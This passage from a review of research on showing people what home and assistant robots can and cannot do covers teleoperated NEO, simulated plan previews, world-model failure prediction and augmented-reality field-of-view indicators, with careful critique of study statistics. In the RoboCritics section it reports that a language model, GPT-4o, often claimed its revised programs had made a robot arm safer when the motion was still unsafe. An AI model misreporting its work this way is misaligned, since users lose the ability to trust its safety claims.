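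The page gives "Walk to Person" and "Put Away Dishes" as examples under the heading "Autonomous". In November 2025, the NESS warned readers not to expect NEO to put away dishes without an operator. The page has no date, and the software may have improved since that warning. In a later press release, 1X says that NEO can now generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios", a claim that is even harder to check than the two examples on the page. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a report in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset almost a year after pre-orders opened. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by NEO's new hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but thought that the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

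Some limits were much clearer. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive said NEO can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy. This is more useful to a buyer than any of the videos, because anyone can work out from it that NEO can't pick up a kitchen knife, even if they haven't seen NEO near one.

Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), specifications, illustrations and performance data are "no more than a general illustration" of the product, and the company doesn't guarantee that any robot will match them. Buyers therefore couldn't treat a chore shown in a video as a promise. Such clauses are common, though, and a separate contract covers the eventual sale. Customers could get their deposit back for up to 14 days after 1X invited them to order.

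Remote operation has legitimate uses. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day controlling a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee, to produce training data for humanoids. Some customers may also not care who is in control as long as the work gets done. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that a woman in San Francisco hired a humanoid cleaner from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, although a person was operating it remotely.

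An owner who misunderstands the arrangement has more to lose. Someone who buys NEO expecting it to clean the bathroom by itself may find that the job requires a 1X employee to take control of the robot and look through its cameras, as Merritt explains.

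## Experiments with simulated previews of a plan

A simulated preview shows what the user's robot would do, on the table in front of it, if it carried out a plan for the user's own request, whereas a publicity video shows a robot doing a chore in somebody else's kitchen. The user can watch the preview, change the plan and watch again before the real arm moves.

### What a path, an animation and a physics simulation can reveal

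Suppose someone asks a robot arm to carry a bowl past a vase and drop it into a box. The simplest preview is a line showing the hand's path through the air. From this line, the person could see that a plan takes the bowl to the wrong end of the table, but not that the elbow will hit the vase, because the line leaves out the rest of the arm.

*ERUPT* (2025) is a toolkit for planning robot motions in augmented reality. The user drags a virtual arm's hand to a goal, then walks around the animation to see how close the arm comes to any obstacles. If the motion looks safe, the user sends it to the real arm.

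Unlike an animation of the arm, a physics simulation also shows what happens to the bowl, because it calculates how objects move when the robot pushes, grips or drops them.

| Fault in the plan | Drawn path | Animated robot | Physics simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand goes to the wrong place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The elbow hits the vase | No | Yes, if the user can see the vase | Yes, if the simulation includes the vase |
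| The bowl lands on the rim of the box and falls out | No | No | Yes |
| The bowl is too heavy for the arm | No | No | Only if the simulated bowl weighs as much as the real one |

If the robot's camera has missed the vase, a simulation built from the camera's data will show a clear path to the box. Augmented reality avoids part of this problem, because the user sees the virtual arm against the real room and may notice its elbow passing through the vase.

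A robot arm's whole motion is hard to draw clearly. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, first tried a looping animation, but users had to watch it several times to inspect the whole motion. Drawing every position of the arm at once looked cluttered. They settled on a few snapshots of the arm along its route, coloured from light to dark to show the direction. In a pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), six people tried a cloud of semi-transparent arms. They found it useful for judging how much space the robot would take up, but it hid parts of the scene they needed to see, and the researchers left it out of their main study.

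### SHRIMP: a plan that users can read, run and edit

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, describe a system that combines a physics simulation with a written plan for two robot arms. It works as follows:

1. A depth camera locates the objects on the table, and the software puts copies of them in a simulated workspace.
2. The user types a request, such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box."
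3. A language model, GPT-5.1, receives the request, the objects' positions and a list of primitives, and writes a plan.
4. The user watches the simulated arms carry out the plan, then steps through it one primitive at a time.
5. The user changes the plan by rewording the request, adding or reordering primitives, or editing their settings. A red arrow in the simulation marks any position that the user is editing.
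6. Once satisfied, the user runs the plan on the real arms.

The plan's high-level primitives, such as "pick and place", expand into low-level ones, such as "move to pose", "grasp" and "release". One participant's plan for setting out a bowl, a cup and a spoon had three high-level primitives that expanded into 26 low-level steps.

Before the simulation runs, the software checks whether each grasp is close enough to its object and whether either arm will hit the other or something on the table. It corrects any faults it finds, for example by raising the arm's path. This prevents some failures, but users may never learn that the original plan would have failed.

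SHRIMP users can reach a preview soon after typing a request, although the system can take up to a minute and a half to write a plan. In Robo-Blocks, users reached the simulator only after finishing a whole story.

Schroder and colleagues gave each of 35 people one of three jobs: setting the table, pouring two cups into a bowl, or putting two cups and a bowl into a box. Each person did their job three times, each time with a different version of SHRIMP and up to ten minutes to plan. One version hid the plan. Another showed the high-level primitives but didn't let people expand, step through or edit them in detail. The full version let people do all of this.

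People rated the full version as more transparent than the version without a plan, at 4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale. They also felt more in control with it, at 3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale. Both differences are modest, about a third of the typical spread between people. Ratings of the view-only plan did not differ reliably from those of either other version.

All three versions had the simulation, so the experiment measures the value of a plan that people can see and edit, not what a preview adds. People ran the simulation an average of 7.61 times with the full version and 4.65 times when they had no plan to look at, so some of the extra transparency may have come from watching more previews.

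The transparency questionnaire also measures only whether people felt they understood the robot. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The robot's behavior is predictable", but they did not have to predict its behavior. Neither the number of subtasks completed nor the usability ratings differed significantly between the three versions, and usability was rated below average for all of them.

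Some participants described finding a specific misunderstanding. One said the separate steps showed how the system had misinterpreted a request. This is a better sign than a high rating, because someone who finds the step that went wrong can change it.

Other participants learned less than they thought. Six people reported that similar requests produced different plans. Sometimes a new order of primitives left an arm in a position from which it couldn't reach its target. A participant who succeeded once and then failed twice with the same words was "still confused" about why. A preview can show that an arm stops short without showing that the order of the steps caused the problem, and a successful preview may reveal little about what the same request will produce next time.

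SHRIMP's primitives could handle every job in the experiment. "Clean the table" meant putting things in a box, though many people would take it to include wiping, which none of the primitives can do. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would discover a missing ability by watching the simulation or would just keep rewording the request.

### The effort of checking a plan

People also rated the full version of SHRIMP as more demanding to use. Its average score on a task load questionnaire was 37.86, compared with 29.92 for the view-only plan. When Schroder and colleagues looked at each job separately, the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest job. One person who did this job thought the extra controls "seemed unnecessary" because the camera had already found the right positions.

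Only about 12 people did each job, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase in effort on the other two. It therefore doesn't establish that detailed plans add effort only on easy jobs, where people don't need them.

Extra effort isn't necessarily bad. One participant slowed down with the full version to check the robot's response at every step, as a cautious designer would want. But people didn't complete significantly more of the job with that version. Until an experiment shows that checking catches errors, the only known benefit of the extra effort is a stronger feeling of control.

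Part of the effort comes from working with coordinates, which SHRIMP uses to show positions, such as that of a cup. Some users typed instructions like "Move the bowl to the left 3 inches" even when they could have edited the coordinates directly. Others preferred typing a value to describing a place in words.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, instead translate the robot's plan into short descriptions, which users correct by talking to a language model. The description of a cup's final position might be "plate center, touching, turning 90°". This is much easier to read than coordinates, but it loses detail because the software names the nearest reference point and rounds angles to the nearest 45 degrees. A cup in the middle of the plate and one a little to the side could therefore have the same description, although a simulation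 would show the difference.

Schroder and colleagues suggest introducing the detailed controls gradually. A sensible version would show the simulation and the high-level plan first, and reveal the low-level steps when something goes wrong or the user asks for them.

### Do previews improve predictions?

To find out what a preview adds, Rosen and colleagues compared 32 people's predictions about the robot Baxter with and without one. Each person saw the same 14 arm motions with three interfaces and had to say whether the arm would hit any blocks on a table. Half of the motions did, although participants didn't know this.

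With a headset, people saw snapshots of a virtual arm over the real table and could walk around it. With a flat screen, they saw the same snapshots next to a three-dimensional image of the blocks and used a mouse and keyboard to change the view. With no display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit something.

| | Headset | Flat screen | No display |
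|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Average time per motion | 11.95 seconds | 19.39 seconds | Not comparable |
| "I felt I could accurately predict collisions" (7-point scale) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |
| Task load | 35.39 | 42.32 | 37.11 |

The headset was significantly more accurate than either alternative, and people took 38% less time with it than with the screen. An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), gave the saving as 62%, but that figure is the headset time as a share of the screen time. The screen was not reliably better than no display.

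Accuracy alone can flatter people who give the same answer every time, so Rosen and colleagues also calculated a measure called sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real collisions a person caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe motions they wrongly called collisions. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. Someone who always answers "collision" has the same rate for both and scores zero. The average score was 1.79 with the headset, 0.94 with the screen and 0.79 with no display, so the headset helped people tell safe motions from unsafe ones.

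This is much stronger evidence than a transparency rating. It also shows how ratings can mislead. People felt less able to predict collisions when they used the screen than when they had no display, although they were at least as accurate with the screen. They also rated having no display as the most usable condition, slightly above the headset, even though they made more mistakes with no display than with the headset.

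The comparison with no display is limited because that condition always came first, and people may have improved with practice. They also had a different task in that condition, since they had to stop a moving arm at the right moment instead of inspecting a plan. The comparison between headset and screen is better because half the participants used each one first, but the two displays gave people different views of the blocks. Rosen and colleagues had arranged the blocks so that some hid others. The screen showed an image from a sensor mounted near the robot, while people with the headset could walk around the real table. Some of the headset's advantage may have come from a better view of the blocks rather than of the arm.

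Even with the headset, people misjudged one motion in four. The virtual arm didn't always line up with the real one, and the researchers noticed it drift by several centimetres over long use. This misalignment matters little when a motion goes straight through a block, but it makes a near miss impossible to judge.

Participants also learned about particular motions rather than what Baxter could do in general. Someone could correctly predict that the arm would hit a block without knowing whether it could pick that block up.

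The same limit applies to much of this research. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 separate messages that robots gave to people. More than half were about the robot's upcoming movements. Only 12 showed what the robot had detected around it, the information P02 missed most in the Robo-Blocks study.

Pascher and colleagues also sort the messages by who receives them. The largest group, 94 messages, was for observers, who supervise a robot and step in when necessary. Rosen's participants had this role, as does anyone checking a plan. Coworkers do their own tasks in the same space, and they may need a different display. *Mind the ARm* (Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues, 2020) compared three augmented-reality displays while people did a small task next to an industrial arm. One showed the arm's path, another its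 future positions, and the third the whole volume in which it would be active. Participants turned their heads least and felt safest with the volume display. Showing the volume is a good way to keep people out of a robot's way, but it wouldn't help them check whether the arm was going to pick up the right cup.

Other experiments with coworkers are harder to interpret. *ARviz* (2021) describes a display that showed people a mobile robot on the far side of a wall, with an arrow showing its direction. People rated the risk of a collision at 2.3 with the display and 4.1 without it. The lower rating is an improvement only if people had overestimated the risk without the display.

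### Automatic critics

Expert operators know what to look for in a preview. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robotics competition team that previewed each movement as its humanoid climbed out of a car, because a fall would have lost them the contest. They could look for collisions and badly chosen arm positions. A novice may see an arm move smoothly on screen and not realise that it is moving dangerously fast.

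*RoboCritics* adds five automatic critics to a simulation. They flag collisions, excessive speed, motions that take up too much space, places where the arm could trap a hand, and "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point. For example, if the arm exceeds the recommended speed of one metre per second, the user gets a warning and can press a button to send the warning to GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the program. GPT-4o then rewrites the program, and the user can run the simulation again.

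Eighteen people used the system to program a robot arm for three jobs. Everyone had the simulation, but only half had the critics. Afterwards, the researchers used the same critics to score every program from 0 to 10, with two points for each critic that found no problem and one for each that gave only a warning.

| Average program score | With critics | Without critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 |
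| Sorting apples | 6.67 | 5.44 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 |

The differences were significant for recycling and sorting but not for breakfast, because breakfast scores varied too much within each group. An improvement of 1.2 points is about the same as clearing one warning. Task load did not change significantly, perhaps because pressing a button is easier than finding a fault.

The score was based on the critics' complaints, so people who could see those complaints were bound to do well on it. The programs did improve on the hazards that the critics measure, and those hazards are real. But the score doesn't measure whether the robot did the job, so an arm that hardly moved would score highly. One participant found that a fix left the arm stuck avoiding an object it could have gone over.

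It isn't clear how much people learned from the critics either. One participant began to see how changing a number would change the arm's motion. Another admitted to "being kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons until the program worked. A final task without the critics would have shown whether people had started to notice unsafe motions themselves.

The researchers also tested giving the critics' rules to the language model instead of using separate critics. The model could revise its programs up to five times for each job, and its average score was 6.3, compared with 7.7 when separate critics examined the motion. Its replies often described how a program had made the arm safer when the motion was still unsafe. The model made all five attempts with separate critics but an average of 2.3 without them, so extra revision may explain part of the improvement. Still, checking the simulated motion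 seems much more reliable than trusting the model's own claims about safety.

### When the simulation succeeds and the robot fails

Simulated previews can mislead users, because the simulated cup may be lighter than the real one or the simulated gripper stronger. A user who has watched the robot put a cup on the shelf three times in simulation will be more confident that the real robot can do it, and may be wrong.

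Better physics only partly solves this problem. SHRIMP uses the same motion-control software for its simulated and real arms, so they should follow a plan in much the same way. But it has to approximate the force of the real grippers, and Schroder and colleagues chose by hand where the robot should grip each object in the study, so an unfamiliar jug would have no grip points. They don't report how often a plan that worked in simulation also worked on the real arms, which is the figure a user would most need.

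A simulation also has to match what is on the table now. The simulated scene in *RoboCritics* came from a fixed file, so if somebody moved an apple, the collision critic would keep checking its old position. SHRIMP's camera avoids this problem but depends on the lighting. The study took place near a large window, and the researchers had to keep adjusting the blinds so that the camera could find the objects.

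Some newer systems replace hand-built simulations with a world model, a program trained on recordings of robots to predict what the camera will see after a given action. In principle, a world model could preview almost any task from a single picture of the room.

*GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot foundation model that makes such predictions about its own actions, and its results suggest that people could sometimes use them to prevent mistakes. Of the 20 failures the researchers examined in ordinary scenes, the model had correctly predicted 19, including one in which the robot never let go of a block. The model still chose the failing actions, but a person who saw the predictions could have stopped the robot. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from how the model perceived the scene. Sometimes the robot took the wrong object, which a user could have noticed in the prediction. In other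 cases the prediction didn't match what happened, and a preview would have misled the user.

World models also tend to predict success, even for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed, then compared the results with a model's predictions. On one set of simulated tasks, the model predicted success for about 80% of the actions that failed and 69% of those that worked. If half of a robot's plans work, a prediction of success from this model should lower a user's confidence in a plan from 50% to about 46%.

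Training the model on verified failures improved its predictions. It then predicted success for 30% of the failures and 62% of the successes, so a favourable prediction would raise a user's confidence in success from 50% to 67%. When a real arm moved a cup, the predicted outcome looked more like success than failure for 12 to 15 of 15 failed actions before this training, and for 4 to 6 afterwards.

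A model that predicts failure more often is not necessarily better, because users who trust it may not ask for things the robot can do. On another set of tasks, Xu's model rarely missed a failure, but only because it predicted failure for nearly every action, including more than 99% of those that worked.

Previews can also give the wrong reason for a failure. In one example from *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a robot drops a cloth, but the world model predicts that it will reach for the basket instead. A user who saw that preview might reword the request when the real problem was the grip. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven models on small changes to simulated scenes that sharply altered a robot's success rate. In one group of tests, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the effect. This is a serious weakness in a home, where people often move things.

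*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used a world model to estimate the success rates of six robot control programs, and the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the real rates (0.983). This would help someone choose between the programs, but a user deciding whether to let the robot carry a particular vase needs a correct prediction for that attempt. A model can estimate a success rate accurately and still be wrong about many individual attempts. For example, if a robot succeeds 60% of the time and a model predicts success for a random 60% of its attempts, the model's estimate of the success rate is exactly right, but only about 52% of its individual predictions are correct.

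*StressDream* (2026) instead steers a world model towards plausible failures, which ordinary predictions often miss. A robot could show the user one preview of the vase reaching the shelf and another of it slipping. The second might prompt the user to put down a cushion, as long as the robot showed it only when a slip was a real possibility.

The last safeguard is to try the plan on the real robot, as SHRIMP users can once they are happy with the simulation. Only this test includes the real gripper and the real weight of the cup. In the *RoboCritics* study, the simulation ran well enough, but trouble with the real gripper kept participants from finishing their tasks. A real test can also break things, so it makes sense to start with an empty plastic cup and fill it only after the robot has put it on the shelf a few times.

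## Marking a robot's limits in the room

A preview can show that a plan will fail, but only after the user has made the plan. A mark on the table could show which cups the robot can see before the user plans anything. Several research groups have tried making such marks with augmented reality (AR), which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the room, usually through a headset.

### Four ways to show a field of view

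Wang and colleagues used AR to show people how narrow Pepper's view is. They tested four indicators, each in a different place between the robot's eyes and the objects on its table:

- **Deepened eye sockets:** the graphics made Pepper's eyeballs look sunken, so that the edges of the sockets seemed to cut off its view.
- **Blocks beside the eyes:** these worked like a horse's blinkers.
- **Panels:** a triangular panel ran from the side of each eye down to the table, where it showed how far the view extended.
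- **Blocks on the table:** these stood like walls at the edges of the view, with nothing connecting them to the robot.

The depth of the sockets depends on their width and the viewing angle they must match. If a socket is *w* wide and the centre of the eyeball lies *d* behind its opening, the lines of sight past the two edges form an angle of 2 arctan(*w*/2*d*). To match Pepper's 54.4 degrees, *d* must be about 0.97*w*, or nearly the width of the socket.

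The 41 participants, all aged 18 to 30, wore a headset and assembled a toy aeroplane. They needed four objects from a cluttered table in front of Pepper. For each one, they asked the robot to hand it over if they thought it could see the object, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they were right. Everyone made one guess without an indicator, one with the sockets, one with the blocks beside the eyes, and a last one with either the panels or the blocks on the table. The percentages in the paper therefore correspond to roughly these counts:

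| Indicator | Correct guesses | Average confidence (out of 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 5.73 | 9.6 seconds |
| Deepened eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 5.61 | 11.0 seconds |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5.32 | 9.5 seconds |
| Panels reaching the table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.19 | 6.6 seconds |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5.85 | 11.4 seconds |

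One person guessed wrong with the blocks on the table and four did with the panels, a difference of 14 percentage points. With so few guesses, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100% for the blocks and from 58% to 95% for the panels.

Wang and colleagues conclude that all four indicators improved accuracy, but they tested each score against 50%, the score expected from guessing at random, rather than against the score without an indicator. That baseline is also too low. Two of the four objects were always in Pepper's view, one was always outside it, and the fourth was in view half the time, so someone who believed that Pepper could see everything would have been right about 62% of the time. People scored close to that with no indicator. Compared with 62%, the sockets and the table blocks still look clearly helpful. The panels may have helped, but the blocks beside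 the eyes made little difference, if any.

The order of the guesses may also have favoured the panels and the table blocks. Wang and colleagues always showed these last because they plainly reveal the answer, and by then people had already thought about Pepper's eyesight three times.

People were about as confident without an indicator as with one. Even those who guessed wrong without an indicator rated their confidence at 5.57 out of 7. People this confident are unlikely to look for a robot's limits, so if an indicator has to be switched on, those who need it may never see it.

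### Why people misread the panels

The panels were supposed to block off the parts of the table that Pepper couldn't see. But the headset, a HoloLens 2, can only add light to a scene, not block it, so people could still see objects through the translucent panels. The four people who guessed wrong took the panels for two cones of vision shining from Pepper's eyes and assumed it could see whatever was inside them. One thought Pepper could see a tool because "the flare illuminated the red screwdriver".

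This mistake reverses the meaning of the indicator. The four people were also very sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 6.5. Without an indicator, they might have made the same guesses but would have had less reason to trust those guesses.

Wang and colleagues suggest using rectangular panels, which look less like beams, or a headset that shows the room through cameras, such as Apple's Vision Pro. Software in that kind of headset can paint over an object completely. It might be simpler to mark the area the robot *can* see, since some people read the panels that way anyway.

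The panels' one advantage was speed. People took almost five seconds longer with the blocks on the table, and some seemed to spend that time working out how the blocks related to the robot's eyes. One participant did this by treating their own arms as the walls and considering what they could see between them. Designers might save that time by connecting the table marks to the eyes, if they can do it without drawing something that looks like a beam.

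### Signals for cameras, lasers and microphones

In *Reimagining RViz*, Groechel, O'Connell and colleagues marked what a camera can see with a translucent pyramid that spread out from the robot's eye. Roboticists use RViz, a program, to view a robot's sensor data, and the researchers wanted AR graphics that would make such data clear to anyone. They showed 150 people online ten-second videos about six abilities, with four versions of the graphics for each ability. People rated the versions with the pyramid as much clearer than those without it, and many correctly understood that it enclosed the part of the scene the robot could see.

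Before revealing what each set of videos was about, the researchers asked people to name the ability.

| Ability in the videos | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Understanding speech | 75% |
| Detecting faces | 73% |
| Planning a route | 68% |
| Seeing with a camera | 57% |
| Measuring distance with lasers (LiDAR) | 41% |
| Working out where a sound comes from | 39% |

(The paper prints 58.7% for the last ability, but it also gives a count of 58 people, which is 39% of 150.) Fewer than half of the viewers recognised the laser sensor, although the graphics showed its beams or the points they hit. People have no such sense, so they may need a few words of explanation with the picture. Viewers answered once per ability, after watching all four versions, so we can't tell from the results whether the pyramid helped anyone recognise the camera.

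People who recognised an ability still didn't know its limits. Some couldn't tell whether the robot was only looking at the people in front of it or also recording them, and one suggested a small red light that would turn on during recording. Others wanted to know whether a robot that drew green boxes around faces could tell one person from another. A box shows that the robot has detected a face, but a viewer could easily assume that it can also identify the person. Some participants therefore wanted the graphics to also show what the robot was *not* doing, much as P02 had asked of the Robo-Blocks description.

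### Limits attached to objects

A robot may see a bottle perfectly well and still be unable to reach it. Wang, Kari and Abtahi (2026), in *Explainable OOHRI*, a different team from the one that worked with Pepper, describe a system called X-OOHRI that shows what a robot can do with each object in a room. The user wears a headset, points a controller at a real object, and drags a life-size virtual copy of it to where the robot should put it. Five cues guide the user:

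1. A white circle appears on any object for which the system has an action.
2. A round menu lists the actions. Those that are impossible at the moment are grey, and those that never suit the object are missing, such as "Stack" for a ball.
3. The virtual copy turns red if the robot can't do what the user is asking.
4. A tag gives the reason in a few words.
5. An animation previews a way around the problem.

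The grey, the red and the tags depend on a feasibility check, which the paper writes as a function:

*f* : *R* × *O* × *S* → *e*

*R* is the set of actions the available robots can perform, and *O* is the set of actions that suit the chosen object. *S* is the state of the world, including where everything is and which places the robot can get to. The output, *e*, is the condition that fails. For picking something up, the function checks whether the robot can reach the object, then whether the object fits the gripper, then whether the arm can lift it. A second function, *ε*(*e*), turns the failed condition into the text on the tag.

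Suppose someone wants a robot to move a bottle from a shelf 1.6 metres high to a soda machine. The robot can reach up to 1.1 metres, open its gripper to 15 cm and lift 2 kg. "Move" is in both *R* and *O*, so the menu offers it. But *S* puts the bottle half a metre above the robot's reach, so *e* is the height condition and *ε*(*e*) is "Too high to reach". The bottle's copy turns red and won't move. The user can then choose "Alternative", and a similar bottle on a lower shelf flashes. This bottle is within reach, 7 cm wide and weighs half a kilogram, so it passes all three checks. As the user drags its copy to the soda machine, the system checks whether the robot can also reach that spot.

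The user could instead lift the first bottle down by hand, or choose "Ignore" and let the robot try. A fourth option, "Auto", has the robot move other objects out of the way, but that wouldn't help with a bottle that is too high.

The red colouring changes as the copy moves, so users can also explore the robot's limits. For example, they can slide the copy of a book up a bookcase until it turns red, and learn within seconds how high the robot can place the book. With tags like these, some Robo-Blocks users might not have had to search through the folders.

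### What users of X-OOHRI remembered

Wang, Kari and Abtahi tried the system with 14 people aged 18 to 25, half of whom had no robotics experience. The tasks included getting a bottle to a soda machine and filling it, and having a robot vacuum an aisle scattered with books. The researchers built in obstacles, such as a bottle that was out of reach and a closed door that the participant had to open before the vacuum robot could get through.

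All 14 people finished, and all agreed that the system had helped them understand what the robots could and couldn't do. Nine strongly agreed that it had helped them understand the limits. All 14 had encountered the door and the bottle within the previous hour, but when they described the robot's limits afterwards, only nine mentioned that it couldn't vacuum under objects, seven that it couldn't open a closed door, and five that it couldn't reach beyond a certain range.

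The gap is too wide to treat users' agreement as a measure of how much they had learned, though they may not have mentioned everything they knew. Ten did recall opening a door for the robot, and a direct question, such as "Can it open a door?", would probably have produced more correct answers. Users may also have had little reason to memorise limits that the system would point out again.

Participants' success at the tasks isn't a good measure of what they learned either, because the system would have blocked impossible actions even for someone who had learned nothing. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have done as well with a written list.

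Some participants probably overestimated what the robots could do. One said, "It could also map object locations," but the researchers had modelled the objects by hand before the study, and the headset had scanned the room. Participants also tended to talk about "the robot" as if the arm and the vacuum cleaner were one machine. Attaching actions to objects encourages this, because the user picks a book or a patch of floor and never has to consider which robot will act.

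No physical robot took part in the study, so participants never saw an approved action go wrong. In separate trials, a real mobile robot with an arm attempted 20 pick-and-place instructions from the system and succeeded in 16 (80%). The function returns either a reason for failure or nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a cup that the robot hardly ever drops from one that it drops one time in five. A tag with a measured success rate would be more informative, but 20 attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely, since the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56% or as high as 94%.

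The graphics can also be misplaced, and were off by an average of 7.5 cm until somebody realigned them, which took about 13 seconds. An error of that size doesn't matter for a bottle half a metre out of reach, but it could put the mark for the edge of a robot's view on the wrong side of a cup.

### Practising inside the robot's limits

People may learn a robot's limits better by working within them for a while than by reading tags. Some researchers have tested this with people who train robots by recording themselves doing a task by hand, which the robot later copies. The recording is useless if the person's hand moves too fast or goes somewhere the robot's arm can't.

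In *ARMADA*, Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024) had 15 people pull a tissue from a box, put a soft toy in a carton and wipe a table with a cloth. A headset showed them virtual robot arms following their hands. The researchers then replayed every recorded movement on real robot arms.

| Stage | Recordings that worked on the robot |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the virtual arms | 3 of 225 (1.3%) |
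| With the virtual arms visible | 160 of 225 (71.1%) |
| After the virtual arms disappeared | 75 of 225 (33.3%) |

The last row is the most interesting because people kept some of the benefit after the graphics were turned off. They said they could still picture the arms. Few experiments on showing a robot's limits test what users can do once the display is off.

The first row makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the researchers told people in that stage to move naturally and only later asked them to move so that the robot would succeed. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so some of the gain came from the new instruction and from practice. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the instruction was the same. Removing the arms cut the success rate by more than half, even after people had practised with them. The participants were also not typical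 end users, since seven of the 15 described their robotics experience as advanced or expert.

*ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added warnings to a similar display. A rectangular frame showed what the robot's camera could see, so the demonstrator knew to keep the work inside it. The frame turned yellow if the person moved too fast for the robot and flashed blue if the virtual arm hit something. Half of the 20 people who tried it had never collected data for robots or worked on robot learning. Their recordings worked on the robot more often than those they made with an older system that gave no feedback, though the two systems also differed in other ways. The method is still in use in *RUMI* (2026), which describes a hand-held gripper whose user sees the target robot in a headset while recording.

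In *FeasibleCap*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a phone on a hand-held gripper and showed a virtual robot arm on its screen. The virtual arm turned red and the phone vibrated when a movement was out of reach, was too fast or would make the arm hit itself. With this feedback, 16 of 20 recordings worked on the real arm, compared with 10 of 20 without it. Most of the gain came from tossing a block into a bin, where successes rose from 2 of 10 to 6 of 10.

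For the simpler job of putting a block in a bin, the software classified an average of 83% of each unguided movement as impossible for the robot. Eight of the ten recordings still worked when the robot replayed them. This may be partly because the real arm started each replay from wherever its hand was, so a movement out of reach for the virtual arm could be within reach for the real one. Users who trusted such a red signal might give up on many things the robot can do.

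### Headsets, phones and changes to the robot

Someone watching a video is unlikely to be wearing a headset when they ask the robot for a cup it can't see. The HoloLens 2 headset's display is also only 43 degrees wide, narrower than Pepper's own view, so participants had to sit 3.3 metres back and roll their chairs along the table to see each indicator in full. Four of the 14 people who tried X-OOHRI said they needed extra technical support.

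A phone can also show a robot's limits, and more people have one to hand. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes an Android app that draws a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone over the phone's view of the room. In a test with 58 people, the average score was 86.5% on questions such as whether an object would block the robot. NYU Tandon presents this as a significant improvement but gives no score for people without the app, so the test shows that people can understand such graphics on a phone, but not how much the graphics help. The user also has to hold the phone and remember to point it at the robot.

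A display on the robot itself avoids both problems. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) describes a robot whose eyes are screens that show a reflection of whatever it is looking at. In an experiment, 33 people gave the robot instructions and said "stop" if it was about to make a mistake. With the reflections, they felt much better informed (4.9 against 3.42 on a questionnaire about the robot's information processing), but they stopped it only 0.85 seconds sooner on average. Most seemed to notice when it looked at the wrong plate but waited for the arm to move before speaking. Nobody had explained the eyes to them, so they may have been right to wait. The reflections don't show what the robot is unable to see, although a user who never sees a cup reflected might guess that the robot hasn't noticed it.

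Deeper eye sockets are cheaper still, because a manufacturer could build them into the robot's head. They need no power or alignment, turn with the head, and work for visitors who have never heard of AR. Wang and colleagues recommend the sockets for robots without other indicators, and think they worked well because people could compare them with their own eyes.

That recommendation seems reasonable, but participants saw only a virtual version of the sockets, through a headset. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a virtual arm on a robot worked as well as a real one for pointing at objects, which makes it more likely that real sockets would work too. Somebody still needs to build them and test them on people without headsets. Owners can't easily deepen the eyes of a robot they already have. Sockets also can show only the limits of a robot's sight, not whether a bottle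 is too high for it to reach or too heavy for it to lift.

For existing robots, Wang and colleagues are exploring gestures. A robot could hold its hands beside its eyes like blinkers, or stretch out both arms to show the edges of its view. This adds no cost if the robot has suitable arms, but the robot has to stop work to gesture. They also suggest an overhead projector that draws the edges on the table, where the marks were most accurate in their experiment. Everyone in the room could see the lines without a headset.

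They think their blocks on the table are possible only in AR. Real blocks would certainly get in the way, but two strips of coloured tape would not. For a robot that stays at one workbench, the tape might work as well and cost almost nothing. It would be accurate only while the robot faced straight ahead. If the robot often turns its head, a projector that moves the lines to match would be worth the extra money.

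## Making the description true of the robot

Tape marking the edge of a robot's view helps only if it is in the right place, and a capability list, preview or red warning helps only if the facts behind it are correct. Designers can get those facts from the maker's data sheet, the programmer's list of primitives, the robot's estimate of its chances of success, or tests of how the robot behaves. Any of these sources can be wrong, and a clear display may make people more confident in the mistake.

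### What the prompts leave out

When a language model speaks for a robot, developers describe the robot in the model's prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation. If they leave out that the robot has no arms, the model may offer to fetch a cup.

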